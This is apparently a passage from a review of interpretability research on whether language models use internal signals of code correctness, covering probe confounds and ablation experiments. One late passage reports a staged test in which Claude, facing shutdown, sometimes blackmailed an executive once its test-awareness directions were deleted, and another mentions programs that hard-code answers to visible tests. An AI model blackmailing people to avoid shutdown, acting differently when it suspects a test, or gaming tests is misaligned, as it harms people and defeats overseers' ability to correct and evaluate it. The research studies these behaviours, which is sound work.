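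The comparison between the chip and a language model is limited. The chip has little of the redundancy found in the larger GPT-2 models, since about 44 per cent of its transistors were indispensable for all three games. Checking whether a lesioned chip can still draw a game's first frame is also a crude test. Jonas and Kording note that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers can come closer to that control with a language model by choosing pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

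Researchers who lesion language models, however, have no circuit diagram to check their results against. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using the human brain as a reference instead, because more than a century of work on aphasia has linked damage in particular places to particular language problems. But two systems can make similar errors for different reasons, and stroke patients provide no obvious comparison for information about whether a program passes its tests. Small networks built to compute in a known way would be a closer equivalent of the microprocessor.

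### Differences between brains and models

| | Lesion in a brain | Ablation in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tissue at a location | A component, or a direction computed from labelled examples |
| Precision | Drugs spread, and some neurons may keep firing | Exact arithmetic on chosen layers and tokens |
| Reversal | After minutes to days, or never | Immediate and complete |
| Comparison | Similar trials, or other animals | The same input with and without the ablation |
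| Adaptation | Learning and changes in the circuits | Fixed weights, but later layers respond at once |
| Output | Often one movement per trial | Often hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones |

Most of these differences favour lesion tests in the model, but the choice of target is the main exception. An anatomist can locate MT without knowing which task the monkey will perform, and silencing it tests what that area contributes, whatever information its neurons carry. A correctness direction is fitted to correctness labels, so it may track another property that correlates with those labels. If it does, a null result is not evidence about whether the model uses correctness information, and the refit check cannot detect the problem.

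The effects of an ablation are harder to interpret when a code model generates a whole program, because the model chooses each token based on the ones it has already written. Most lesion experiments in animals avoid this difficulty by ending the trial after one response. If an ablation changed each choice with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, a 200-token program would contain at least one change 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). After the first change, the ablated model is continuing a different program from the intact one, so later differences could come from the ablation itself or from the altered text.

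Researchers can separate these effects by giving both versions of the model the same fixed program and comparing their next-token scores at every position. They can also remove the hook partway through and let the intact model continue from the altered text. Neither comparison replaces testing the finished programs, because a model given fixed text cannot react to its own changes.

Those reactions may include repair. If a hook deletes a correctness signal at only some positions, later positions may recompute it from the tokens already in the context. The model might also write a different program that passes the same tests. Ahmad et al. and Gupta et al. measured compensation only at a single answer token, where neither kind of repair can occur.

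## What probes of code correctness read

A probe trained on test results may detect something other than correctness, because passing and failing programs also tend to differ in task difficulty, length, style and the model's confidence. The published results suggest that many probes rely on these differences, and that less of the signal is specific to correctness than one would conclude from the headline figures.

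### Picking the correct program out of four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues gave a model one program at a time, together with its task, and recorded the activations at the last token. For each task, they paired the benchmark's reference solution with a failed attempt by another language model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most.

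To test the direction, the researchers scored four programs per task, only one of them correct, and counted how often the correct one scored highest. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval, which has short interview-style problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries. With the best direction for each model and benchmark, the correct program scored highest on 41 to 63 per cent of tasks. They also asked the models to rate each program in words or to answer true or false, and these answers identified the correct program at most 41 per cent of the time.

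Because all four programs were for the same task, the direction could not identify the correct one by detecting difficulty, but it could do so by detecting who wrote it, since every correct program was a reference solution and every incorrect one came from a language model. The two groups differ in token probability. On BigCodeBench, the program with the highest average token probability was the correct one on only 5 or 6 per cent of tasks, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Discarding that program and guessing among the other three would succeed about 32 per cent of the time, without any analysis of what the programs do.

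In a second experiment, all the candidates had the same author. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction had to choose among them. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program on BigCodeBench, using directions from that benchmark's own pairs:

| Model | Direction, four programs | Direction, own ten programs | Token probability, own ten | Random choice, own ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
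| Mistral | 51.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | 54.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama | 50.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| OpenCoder | 56.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

The direction went from twice the chance rate to slightly below it for every model. The percentages for the models' own programs are low because three stronger models had failed all of these tasks. Mistral's 1.4 per cent is 5 tasks out of 367, compared with 13 for random choice, so the direction may not really be worse than chance, but it no longer has an advantage. On HumanEval, the direction beat random choice for two models, tied with it for one and did worse for the fourth.

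Directions from a small synthetic dataset did better, beating random choice for three of the four models on each benchmark. One language model had written both the correct and the incorrect programs in that dataset, so some correctness signal seems to remain when every program has the same author. The gains were at most about three percentage points, except for Qwen on HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 64.5 to 85.1 per cent. That result only matched the model's pass@1 when it wrote a single program with less random sampling.

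### Programs that differ only in the fault

The results also depend heavily on how researchers compute the direction. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, repeated the four-program test in 576 configurations. They varied the formula for the direction, the tokens from which they took activations, the wording of the prompt, the source of the programs, the benchmark and the model. The difference of means generally beat principal component analysis, but no other choice was consistently best. With one simple prompt, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71 to 77 per cent on BigCodeBench, and using the last token gave 48 to 54 per cent. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65 to 75 per cent against 50 to 64.

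The directions transferred poorly between datasets. Directions fitted on programs from BigCodeBench averaged 52 per cent accuracy on that benchmark, compared with 35 per cent for those fitted on MBPP+, a set of beginner-level tasks, and 22 per cent for those fitted on synthetic tasks. A direction that tracked correctness in general should have lost much less accuracy.

To isolate the fault, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues built new pairs by breaking correct programs. A tool made one small edit to a reference solution, such as changing a + b to a − b, and they kept the edited program only if it failed the tests. The direction derived from these pairs separated correct from broken programs in further pairs of the same kind, with 83.3 per cent accuracy for BigCodeBench and 71.6 per cent for HumanEval. Difficulty and authorship cannot explain this accuracy, because both programs in a pair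 had the same task, the same style and almost the same length.

Yet in the four-program test on BigCodeBench, using the same direction selected the correct program only 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for directions from ordinary pairs. This was partly because the layer that best separated broken copies was not the best one for independent programs. Choosing the layer on the benchmark's own programs raised accuracy to 32.9 per cent. On HumanEval, the direction from broken copies did almost as well as the one from ordinary pairs, with 47.6 against 52.8 per cent.

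Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different problem from judging an independent attempt. A random edit often leaves a token that looks out of place, and a direction could detect that token without reflecting what the program does. Comparing the direction with token probability on these pairs would test this, but the team did not repeat the earlier study's comparison with the model's confidence. The ordinary pairs have a different weakness, because much of the 56.7 per cent may come from authorship. A shared correctness signal is more plausible on HumanEval, where both kinds of pair gave similar results.

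### Task difficulty and within-problem AUROC

Many other studies pool attempts at different tasks, so a probe can score well by telling easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, attempted each task ten times. It solved one nine times and the other once.

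Suppose a score is 0.9 for every attempt at the easier task and 0.1 for every attempt at the harder one. It contains no information about any individual attempt. The ten passes and ten failures make 100 pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct ordering:

| Passing attempt at | Failing attempt at | Pairs | Correct orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | Harder task | 81 | 81 |
| Harder task | Easier task | 1 | 0 |
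| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Within-problem AUROC, which uses only the 18 same-task pairs, is 9/18, or 0.5. The two are related by

pooled AUROC = w × within-problem AUROC + (1 − w) × between-problem AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 0.18 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99. In larger datasets w almost vanishes. For one agent that attempted 500 tasks ten times each, w was 0.00068, so perfect ordering of every same-task pair, instead of guessing, would add only about 0.0003 to the pooled figure. If each task has a single attempt, w is zero.

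Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published probe that predicts, four tokens into an answer, whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 for attempts pooled across problems, but 0.496, about chance, for attempts at the same problem. The within-problem figure comes from the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, with 256 attempts at each. In a separate dataset of 192,000 attempts, Bulut scored each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the attempt's text or activations.

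The activations did contain some information about individual attempts. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, its within-problem AUROC reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. With a separate probe for each problem, the signal was strong in only three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed answers were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

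Coding agents show a similar gap. In one set of 80,000 runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on agents' activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Early in a run, these probes and every other predictor they tried had a weak within-task signal, and early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Their test for one agent could reliably detect only values above about 0.554, so it could have missed a small effect. The signal became stronger later in the runs.

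Within-problem AUROC is also limited, because it uses only tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails (203 of the 500 for that agent). It therefore cannot show whether a probe detects anything in attempts at tasks the model always fails.

### Probes that read only the prompt

Repeated attempts would not help with a probe like Di Cicco's, which uses only the activations at the end of the prompt. Every attempt at a task starts from the same prompt, so the model computes the same activations, the probe gives the same score, and its within-problem AUROC has to be 0.5. The attempts diverge only when the software samples tokens at random, which nothing in the prompt can predict. Such a probe can at most estimate the model's chance of solving the task.

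A model's chance of solving a task is not the same as the task's general difficulty, since some tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues decoded both kinds of difficulty from the same activations. Difficulty is a confound for the claim that the activations contain information about a particular program, but not for the claim that they contain an estimate of the model's own chance of success. The model could in principle use such an estimate to choose a simpler algorithm or write more carefully.

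A researcher can separate the two kinds of difficulty by comparing tasks that are equally hard for other models but differ in difficulty for the probed model. A probe that still predicts success on these tasks must be detecting something specific to that model. Removing prompt length, as Di Cicco did, is a weaker version of the same idea.

### Length, wording and confidence

The June 2026 version of Di Cicco's study, *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, reported an AUROC of 0.931 for the probe, 0.911 after removing prompt length, and 0.754 for prompt length alone. All three figures are higher than the revised ones, but the probe clearly beats prompt length in both versions. In the June version, three nonlinear models that used only prompt length did no better than the linear one.

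Answer length is a separate problem. In the June version, the software cut off each program at 768 tokens. The paper's counts imply that 374 first attempts failed, and 138 of those had hit the limit, often with repetitive, broken code. The probe used all the tasks, so it could have gained much of its accuracy by predicting when the model would hit the limit. Truncation is a real cause of failure, but it has little to do with whether the model's algorithm is right. The revised version reports 266 failures, so the labels changed between versions as well as the scores.

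The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is correct, even among answers to the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which is not about code, compares a probe with a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens. It reports that, given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the word classifier identified the right one 76 per cent of the time and the probe 71 per cent. Probes of code need the same comparison with a classifier trained on the program's text. If the text classifier does just as well, the probe may be detecting familiar function names or the absence of a loop.

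The model's confidence is harder to separate from correctness. The last layers turn the activations into token scores, so a linear probe can pick up how strongly the model favours one continuation. On the models' own HumanEval programs, the direction that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues fitted to that benchmark beat token probability for two models and lost to it for the other two. Even if it had won for all four, the direction could still combine confidence with another cue such as style, so the result would not show that it is independent of confidence. A better test measures how much the probe adds to a predictor that already has the token probabilities. Miglani and colleagues compare their probes with several measures of confidence in diffusion models, which refine many tokens in parallel.

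If a direction mainly encodes confidence, ablating it could produce a misleading positive result. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and deleting the direction changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. If the model samples from these probabilities, it will pick the wrong token three times as often. Pass@1 would fall even though the ablation removed no information about which token was right.

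*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) provides a test that avoids several of these problems. Probes on a single token reached an AUROC of 0.90 for whole programs on LiveCodeBench, the source of Di Cicco's tasks, and more elaborate probes that followed the activations through the program brought no consistent gain. This result fits a probe that mainly detects task difficulty, but it also fits one that reads a good summary of the program from a single token. Klassert then took programs known to be wrong and ranked their lines by how likely each was to contain the fault. In the best setting, the top three lines included a faulty one 81 per cent of the time. Task difficulty cannot explain the ranking, because it is the same for every line of a program. Low confidence at the faulty line could explain it, however, and three lines make up much of a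 short program.

### When the signal is available

Except in diffusion models, the signal a probe reads at a given position in the text can affect only the tokens the model writes after that position.

| Where the probe reads | What the signal can still affect | What to measure after a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The whole program | Pass@1 |
| A token inside the program | The rest of the program | How the model completes a fixed partial program |
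| After the program's last token | A later verdict or repair | The verdict, or the share of successful repairs |

A signal at the end of the prompt could influence the whole program, from the choice of algorithm to the last line, but ablating it only at that position may not be enough. Di Cicco's June analysis chose layer 29 of 36, which leaves only seven layers in which that position or later tokens could use the signal. Later tokens could also recompute it from the task. In Bulut's mathematics data, the probe's pooled AUROC at the newest token fell from 0.849 after four tokens to 0.586 after 16, so the difficulty signal had mostly faded there. But the model could still attend to the prompt, where the signal may have remained. A null result would be more informative if the ablation covered the whole prompt and every generated token.

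When a probe detects an error partway through a program, the model may have already written it. In the earlier task of adding up the odd elements in even positions, a model that has written a loop over the odd positions can't change that line, but it could still add a second loop and return its total instead. To test whether the model uses the signal to recover in this way, a researcher can supply the faulty line and compare how often the model recovers with and without the ablation. Pass@1 on programs the model writes from scratch would not separate recovering from an error from avoiding it.

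Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues take their direction from a point after a complete program, which the model had not written in their main experiment. Deleting the direction at that point cannot change the code, so an unchanged pass@1 would be uninformative. The natural output to test is the model's verdict on the program. Testing whether the direction affects how the model writes code requires evidence that it also separates passing from failing attempts while the model is still producing its own code. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies probes to models' own programs at both the last prompt token and the last code token.

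Repair prompts add further cues, because they usually contain the failed program and an error message. In the June version, Di Cicco measured how the activations at the end of the prompt changed between the first attempt and the repair. The average change differed between successful and failed repairs by far more than chance would produce. The difference almost disappeared after Di Cicco controlled for three features of the repair prompt, so it probably reflected the prompt's contents rather than any understanding of the fault. In the revised version, Di Cicco counts only 20 repaired tasks out of 266 failures, compared with 128 successful repairs in June. An ablation that abolished repair altogether would therefore change the outcome of only 20 tasks.

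Coding agents are hard to place in the table because they can return to a program after finishing it. Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an agent's code passes its tests now and whether it will pass a given number of steps later. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was about 0.77 for the current code and 0.55 for the code 25 steps ahead. On SWE-bench Pro, the corresponding values were 0.82 and 0.65.

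These figures pool different tasks, so task difficulty could contribute to them. A probe could also beat chance by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, because each task starts with code that fails its tests and every position before the first edit is labelled "fail". Comparing only positions that follow the same number of edits to the same task would remove both cues. If the probe still beat chance, a lesion could test whether removing the signal makes the agent submit code that still fails or keep editing code that already passes.

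## Ablation experiments on correctness signals

Many researchers have decoded correctness from a model's activations, but few have deleted the signal and checked the programs that the model writes. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) came closest in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They removed one direction from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and the model then failed 84 per cent of the tasks it had solved before. The direction may be necessary for generating code, as they conclude, but it does not follow that the model uses information about whether its code is correct.

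### Choosing a feature to delete

A model tracks far more properties than its residual stream has dimensions, so each dimension helps to record many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull these properties apart. It rewrites a residual stream vector x as a constant b plus a sum of fixed directions d, each multiplied by a strength a:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

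Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises every nonzero strength, so only a few directions are active for any one input. A feature is a direction together with its strength. Ideally a feature responds to a single property, though many respond to several unrelated ones. Tahimic and Cheng used ready-made autoencoders for the model's 26 layers, with about eight times as many features as the vector has dimensions.

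Tahimic and Cheng took their tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 simple Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the comment "# Solution:". The model wrote one program per task, without random sampling, which counted as correct only if it passed all three tests. They recorded the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and used half of the tasks to search for two kinds of feature.

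To find a feature that predicts success, they looked for the largest t-statistic, computed only where the feature was active:

t = (mean strength before passing programs − mean strength before failing ones) / standard error of the difference

To find a feature for steering, they ignored strength and looked at how often the feature was active at all:

separation = share of passing programs with the feature active − share of failing programs with it active

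The top feature had a separation of 0.221, about what a feature would score if it were active before 50 per cent of passing programs and 28 per cent of failing ones. They repeated both searches for features that indicate failure, which gave four features in total. Because there was only one program per task, a feature could score highest in any of these searches by detecting task difficulty rather than correctness.

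### The error detector and a constant guess

Tahimic and Cheng first used the two predicting features as detectors. The one for failure had an F1 score of 0.821, and they describe it as a reliable error alarm. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that really fail, with recall, the share of failing programs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

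When most programs fail, even a useless detector can have a high F1. The model's pass rate was 29.9 per cent, so 70.1 per cent of its programs failed. A rule that flags every program as wrong has a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure feature | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Flag every program as wrong | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
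| Success feature | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Call every program correct | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.460 |

The reported percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, of which 116 passed and 272 failed. If so, the failure feature flagged 381 programs, and four of the seven it did not flag had also failed. Its AUROC of about 0.6 means its activation strength carries a little information about correctness, but the chosen threshold discards nearly all of it.

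Tahimic and Cheng infer from the two F1 scores that the model represents wrong code as an anomaly and has no matching representation of correct code. But the success feature beats its constant-guess baseline and the failure feature does not, which suggests the opposite. They report that the failure feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when they made the sampling much more random. Flagging every program as wrong would score the same if 97 per cent of the programs failed, and very random sampling does make code fail more often.

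### What the lesion removed

Tahimic and Cheng lesioned the steering feature for success, which came from layer 16. They edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that the model could no longer write along the feature's direction. This broke 97 of the 116 programs that had been correct (83.6 per cent). The same edit with a control feature from layer 1, whose activity did not differ between passing and failing programs, broke 22 (19.0 per cent).

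Tahimic and Cheng deleted a different feature from the one that best predicted success, although both came from layer 16. Even the best single feature had an AUROC of only about 0.6, whereas a probe on the full activations can combine thousands of dimensions. They don't report training a new probe after the deletion, so a new probe might have decoded correctness as well as before.

The damaged outputs suggest that the model lost something other than information about correctness. Tahimic and Cheng found that it produced comments or empty strings where it had previously produced working code. The comments were still relevant to the task, so the model seemed able to identify the task but not to write code for it. A model that had lost only information about correctness should still write programs, but more of them would be wrong. The feature also raises the scores of spaces, tabs and comments,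 which fits a permissive role in laying out code better than a role in evaluating its correctness.

A search for correctness features could easily select a feature that is active when the model is about to write code. A response without code always fails, so this feature will be active more often before passing programs. Counting how many of the 97 broken outputs still contained a program would show how much of the damage came from the model not writing code.

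Tahimic and Cheng also searched for a steering feature for failure. The feature they selected, with a separation of 0.201, promoted variants of the word "eight", and adding its direction made the model repeat the digit 8. Blocking it fixed only 2.2 per cent of wrong programs, compared with 5.5 per cent for the control. They accept that the method failed to find a useful failure feature. They had selected the success feature with the same formula, and its score was similar.

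The control is also weak, because a feature from layer 1 may matter little to the later layers whatever it represents. A fairer control would be a layer 16 feature that is active as often and as strongly on these prompts as the chosen feature, but doesn't separate passing programs from failing ones. If deleting several such features left most programs working, the damage would at least be specific to the chosen feature.

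Tahimic and Cheng also steered the intact model by adding the success feature's direction while it wrote. This fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs (11) but broke 14.66 per cent of the correct ones (17), which would lower the pass rate from 29.9 to 28.4 per cent. Some of the repairs were substantial. In one task the model had to count the letters in a string, and its first program returned zero for every letter, but after steering it wrote a loop that counted them. However, a disturbance that carries no information about correctness can also fix a program, because it may push the model onto a different solution. Blocking the control feature fixed 5.5 per cent of the wrong programs, more than steering towards success did.

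### Small effects from incomplete ablations

Tahimic and Cheng measured the model's output but not the information that remained. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on 11 models to tell right answers to factual questions from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. When they erased the relevant subspace, detection fell to chance, so they call the subspace necessary. This result shows that the probe depends on the subspace, but testing whether a model does would require measuring the model's answers after the erasure.

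Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that an ablation barely changed models' answers. They studied 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome, so the shared signal was weak even before the ablation.

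Usama and Chang then deleted the subspace that the probes used, at the layer where the probe worked best, and counted how many answers changed. The first test used only five questions, all of which the 14 smaller models had answered correctly, and 1.5 per cent of answers changed. If every model answered all five, that is about one answer in 70. The second test used questions that at least ten of the 14 models had answered correctly. In the eight models tested, between 3 and 7 per cent of answers changed, averaging 5.5 per cent. They call the signal "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the computation without affecting it.

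The low rates do not establish this, because the later layers may still have had the information after the ablation. Usama and Chang built the subspace from the weights of a logistic regression. With only two classes, a logistic regression has a single weight vector, so they deleted one direction unless they combined several probes. When Jiang deleted one direction in small networks, a newly trained probe nearly always recovered the answer as accurately as before. Usama and Chang do not report training a new probe after the ablation.

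The questions were also unlikely to reveal an ablation's effect through changed answers. The models had answered all of them correctly, and most other models had too, so the right answer probably scored well above the next one. If an ablation cut that lead from 5 points to 1, the answer would stay the same, but measuring the lead would reveal the effect. Even if a model uses a signal of its own success, it may not use it to choose an answer, because "this will be right" doesn't indicate which answer is right. The signal might instead affect how confidently the model words its reply.

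Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63 per cent of these answers in one model, although Usama and Chang point out that this reflects the head's general importance. They report no control with random subspaces, so the 5.5 per cent may be no more than the effect of deleting any subspace of the same size.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, found a larger effect and used stronger controls. They asked models to find paths through small trees and used probes to find the subspace that records where each point lies in the tree. On grade-school mathematics problems that the models had solved, deleting a subspace of this kind lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points, compared with 2.75 for a random subspace. A chat model lost 33.77 points with the probe subspace deleted and 6.23 with a random one deleted. On the tree task, however, deleting six directions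 found by the probes did about as much damage as deleting the six directions in which the activations varied most. These two sets were bound to overlap, because Dawes and colleagues had confined their probes to the ten most variable directions. As in Punglia and colleagues' experiments, random directions were a weak baseline.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) changed the text instead of the activations. Its probes detected whether an earlier value in a chain of reasoning was wrong. Replacing that value reduced how often the probes flagged an error, from 96–100 per cent of cases to 32–39 per cent, but accuracy did not rise proportionally. Because the replacement altered the problem as well as the signal, the paper claims only that the error can be decoded.

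### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A probe's direction may combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In their truth-probe experiment, Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers about whether statements were true, and recorded 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from layer 20. They separated the two kinds of information by ranking the features both on alignment with the probe and on influence on the model's answers. They deleted a set of features by subtracting each one's direction times its strength.

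| What they deleted | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 54 features high on both rankings | 26.9% |
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features high only for the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The whole direction clearly affects the answers, and 16 features account for much of the effect. The 54 shared features had a larger effect than the direction, which is possible because each feature also contains components that the probe does not read. Deleting 96 shared features flipped the most answers, 31 per cent. Deleting all 126 flipped only 10 per cent, because the last 30 pushed the answers the other way.

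The size of the disturbance does not explain the ranking. Deleting the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped about half as many answers as deleting the 16 shared features, even though the probe-aligned features made up 13.9 per cent of the length of the residual stream vector and the shared ones 5.7 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not reflect a general breakdown.

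The model's answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those flips went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model said "True" 710 times. Tiwari and colleagues interpret the pattern as the loss of evidence for "True", but a general push towards "False", regardless of the statement, could produce the same pattern.

Their accuracy figures help to distinguish these explanations. The model's answers were factually correct for 40.3 per cent of statements before the deletion and 33.0 per cent after it. About 74 of the 90 flips must therefore have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This means most flips were on true statements, although the model had said "True" to more false statements than true ones. That pattern favours the explanation that the deletion removed information about truth. But the model had been instructed to lie, so it may have been less confident when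 it said "True" to a true statement, in which case a general push towards "False" would also flip those answers first. Comparing how far the scores moved for true and false statements would show which explanation is right.

Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe that reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and separates correct programs from ones that hard-code answers to the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The probe's average scores for the two kinds of program differed by 3.84 on the original activations, but by only 1.00 on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The remaining 74 per cent of the gap was in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder's features do not capture.

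Deleting features therefore had little effect on the signal. Removing the 50 features that most influenced the probe flipped 32.7 per cent of its predictions on the reconstruction, but 2.1 per cent on the real activations. These figures describe the probe's predictions, so they are not evidence about Qwen3-8B's own output. They show that a search through autoencoder features can miss most of what a code probe uses. Tahimic and Cheng's search, which used a different model and different autoencoders, could have the same problem.

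### Decodable and influential layers

Jiang's layer-by-layer deletions showed that the best place to read a signal may be a poor place to ablate it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same in a transformer that counts objects in images. The model divides an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It bases its answer on an additional token, CLS, which gathers information from the patches. After training, the model counted up to ten black shapes without errors.

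Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from single tokens at each layer. They also copied a token's activations from the model's run on one image into its run on another, for example from an image with two objects to an image with one.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
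| CLS | Middle | Yes, above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Most surprisingly, copying an object's token in the middle layers changed the answer from one to two, even though the same object appears in both images. The token must have carried information about the rest of the image that a linear probe could barely decode.

The model's structure may explain the mismatches. In the middle layers, attention moves information from the object tokens to CLS. A count copied into CLS too early has no lasting effect because later layers add new information to CLS. By the final layers, CLS already holds the answer, so the count in the object tokens is easy to decode but is no longer passed on. Huang and Chang regard this account as preliminary.

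Copying a whole token replaces everything in it, so the effect in the middle layers may not come from the count. In one test, Huang and Chang copied an object's token from an image with four objects into the run on an image with one, and the answer rose only to two. The token may have indicated that there were more objects without giving their number. To show that the model uses the count itself, they would have to change the count and leave the rest of the token alone.

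Language models show a similar mismatch. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could decode correctness even where steering or copying activations did not change the model's expressed confidence. Usama and Chang chose their layer by probe accuracy, so they may have ablated the signal where it was easy to decode but had little effect on later computation. Trying every layer would have been a better test.

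### Targets chosen without correctness labels

Researchers can avoid the confounds of a direction fitted to correctness labels by choosing which components to ablate based on what checking an answer requires. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) took this approach with a model that plays Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. To check an attempt, the model has to compare its result with the target, which is in the prompt. The researchers therefore looked for attention heads that placed at least 10 per cent of their attention on the target when the model had found the right answer. They found 33 among 576, and disabling such heads could stop the model from verifying its own answers. Choosing the heads this way makes their role in the check plausible, but the check is much simpler than working out whether a program is correct.

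In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published ablation experiments on much larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers assigned every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. They measured how small changes in the residual stream affected the model's present and later output, averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts, and took the direction that most raised the token's score. Because the directions were chosen by their effects on output, each has at least some average influence on what the model writes, but the model may not use it in a given task.

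One experiment shows how much a model's use of decodable information can depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages that never named the language they were written in. The researchers could read "Spanish" from its activations about equally often whether it had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. They then replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Claude named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence in it. Those two tasks must have relied on information about Spanish stored in some other form.

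The researchers also split probe directions into used and unused parts, as Tiwari and colleagues had done. They gave the model 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and built a probe for the intermediate concept, here "spider". The part of the probe that could be expressed in word directions accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. Swapping this part for another concept's changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent of cases, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the first part at its original value, so most of the probe direction had little effect of its own.

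An ablation in the same work comes close to a lesion test for the information that a scenario is a test. The researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were readable from its activations, which suggested that it had recognised the test. The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 such tokens. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The fall in such statements partly follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on saying the deleted words. The rise in blackmail is better evidence that the model uses the information, because "blackmail" is not one of the deleted words and a model less aware of the test would be expected to attempt blackmail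 more often.

In a broader ablation, the researchers deleted the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word the model was about to write, so that they would not simply block its answer. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment were nearly unaffected. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it could reread the intermediate results. None of the fourteen tasks involved writing or judging programs. The invited commentaries on the work (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) include one by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which reports an independent replication of some findings on an open model.

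Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude read a program with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the word "ERROR" was readable from its activations. This readout came from a single prompt and is evidence only that the information was decodable. Deleting the "ERROR" direction and then asking Claude whether the program is correct would test whether Claude uses it to judge the program. Testing whether Claude uses it to write code would require a separate deletion during writing, since the language experiment shows that the same readable word can determine one kind of output and leave another unchanged.

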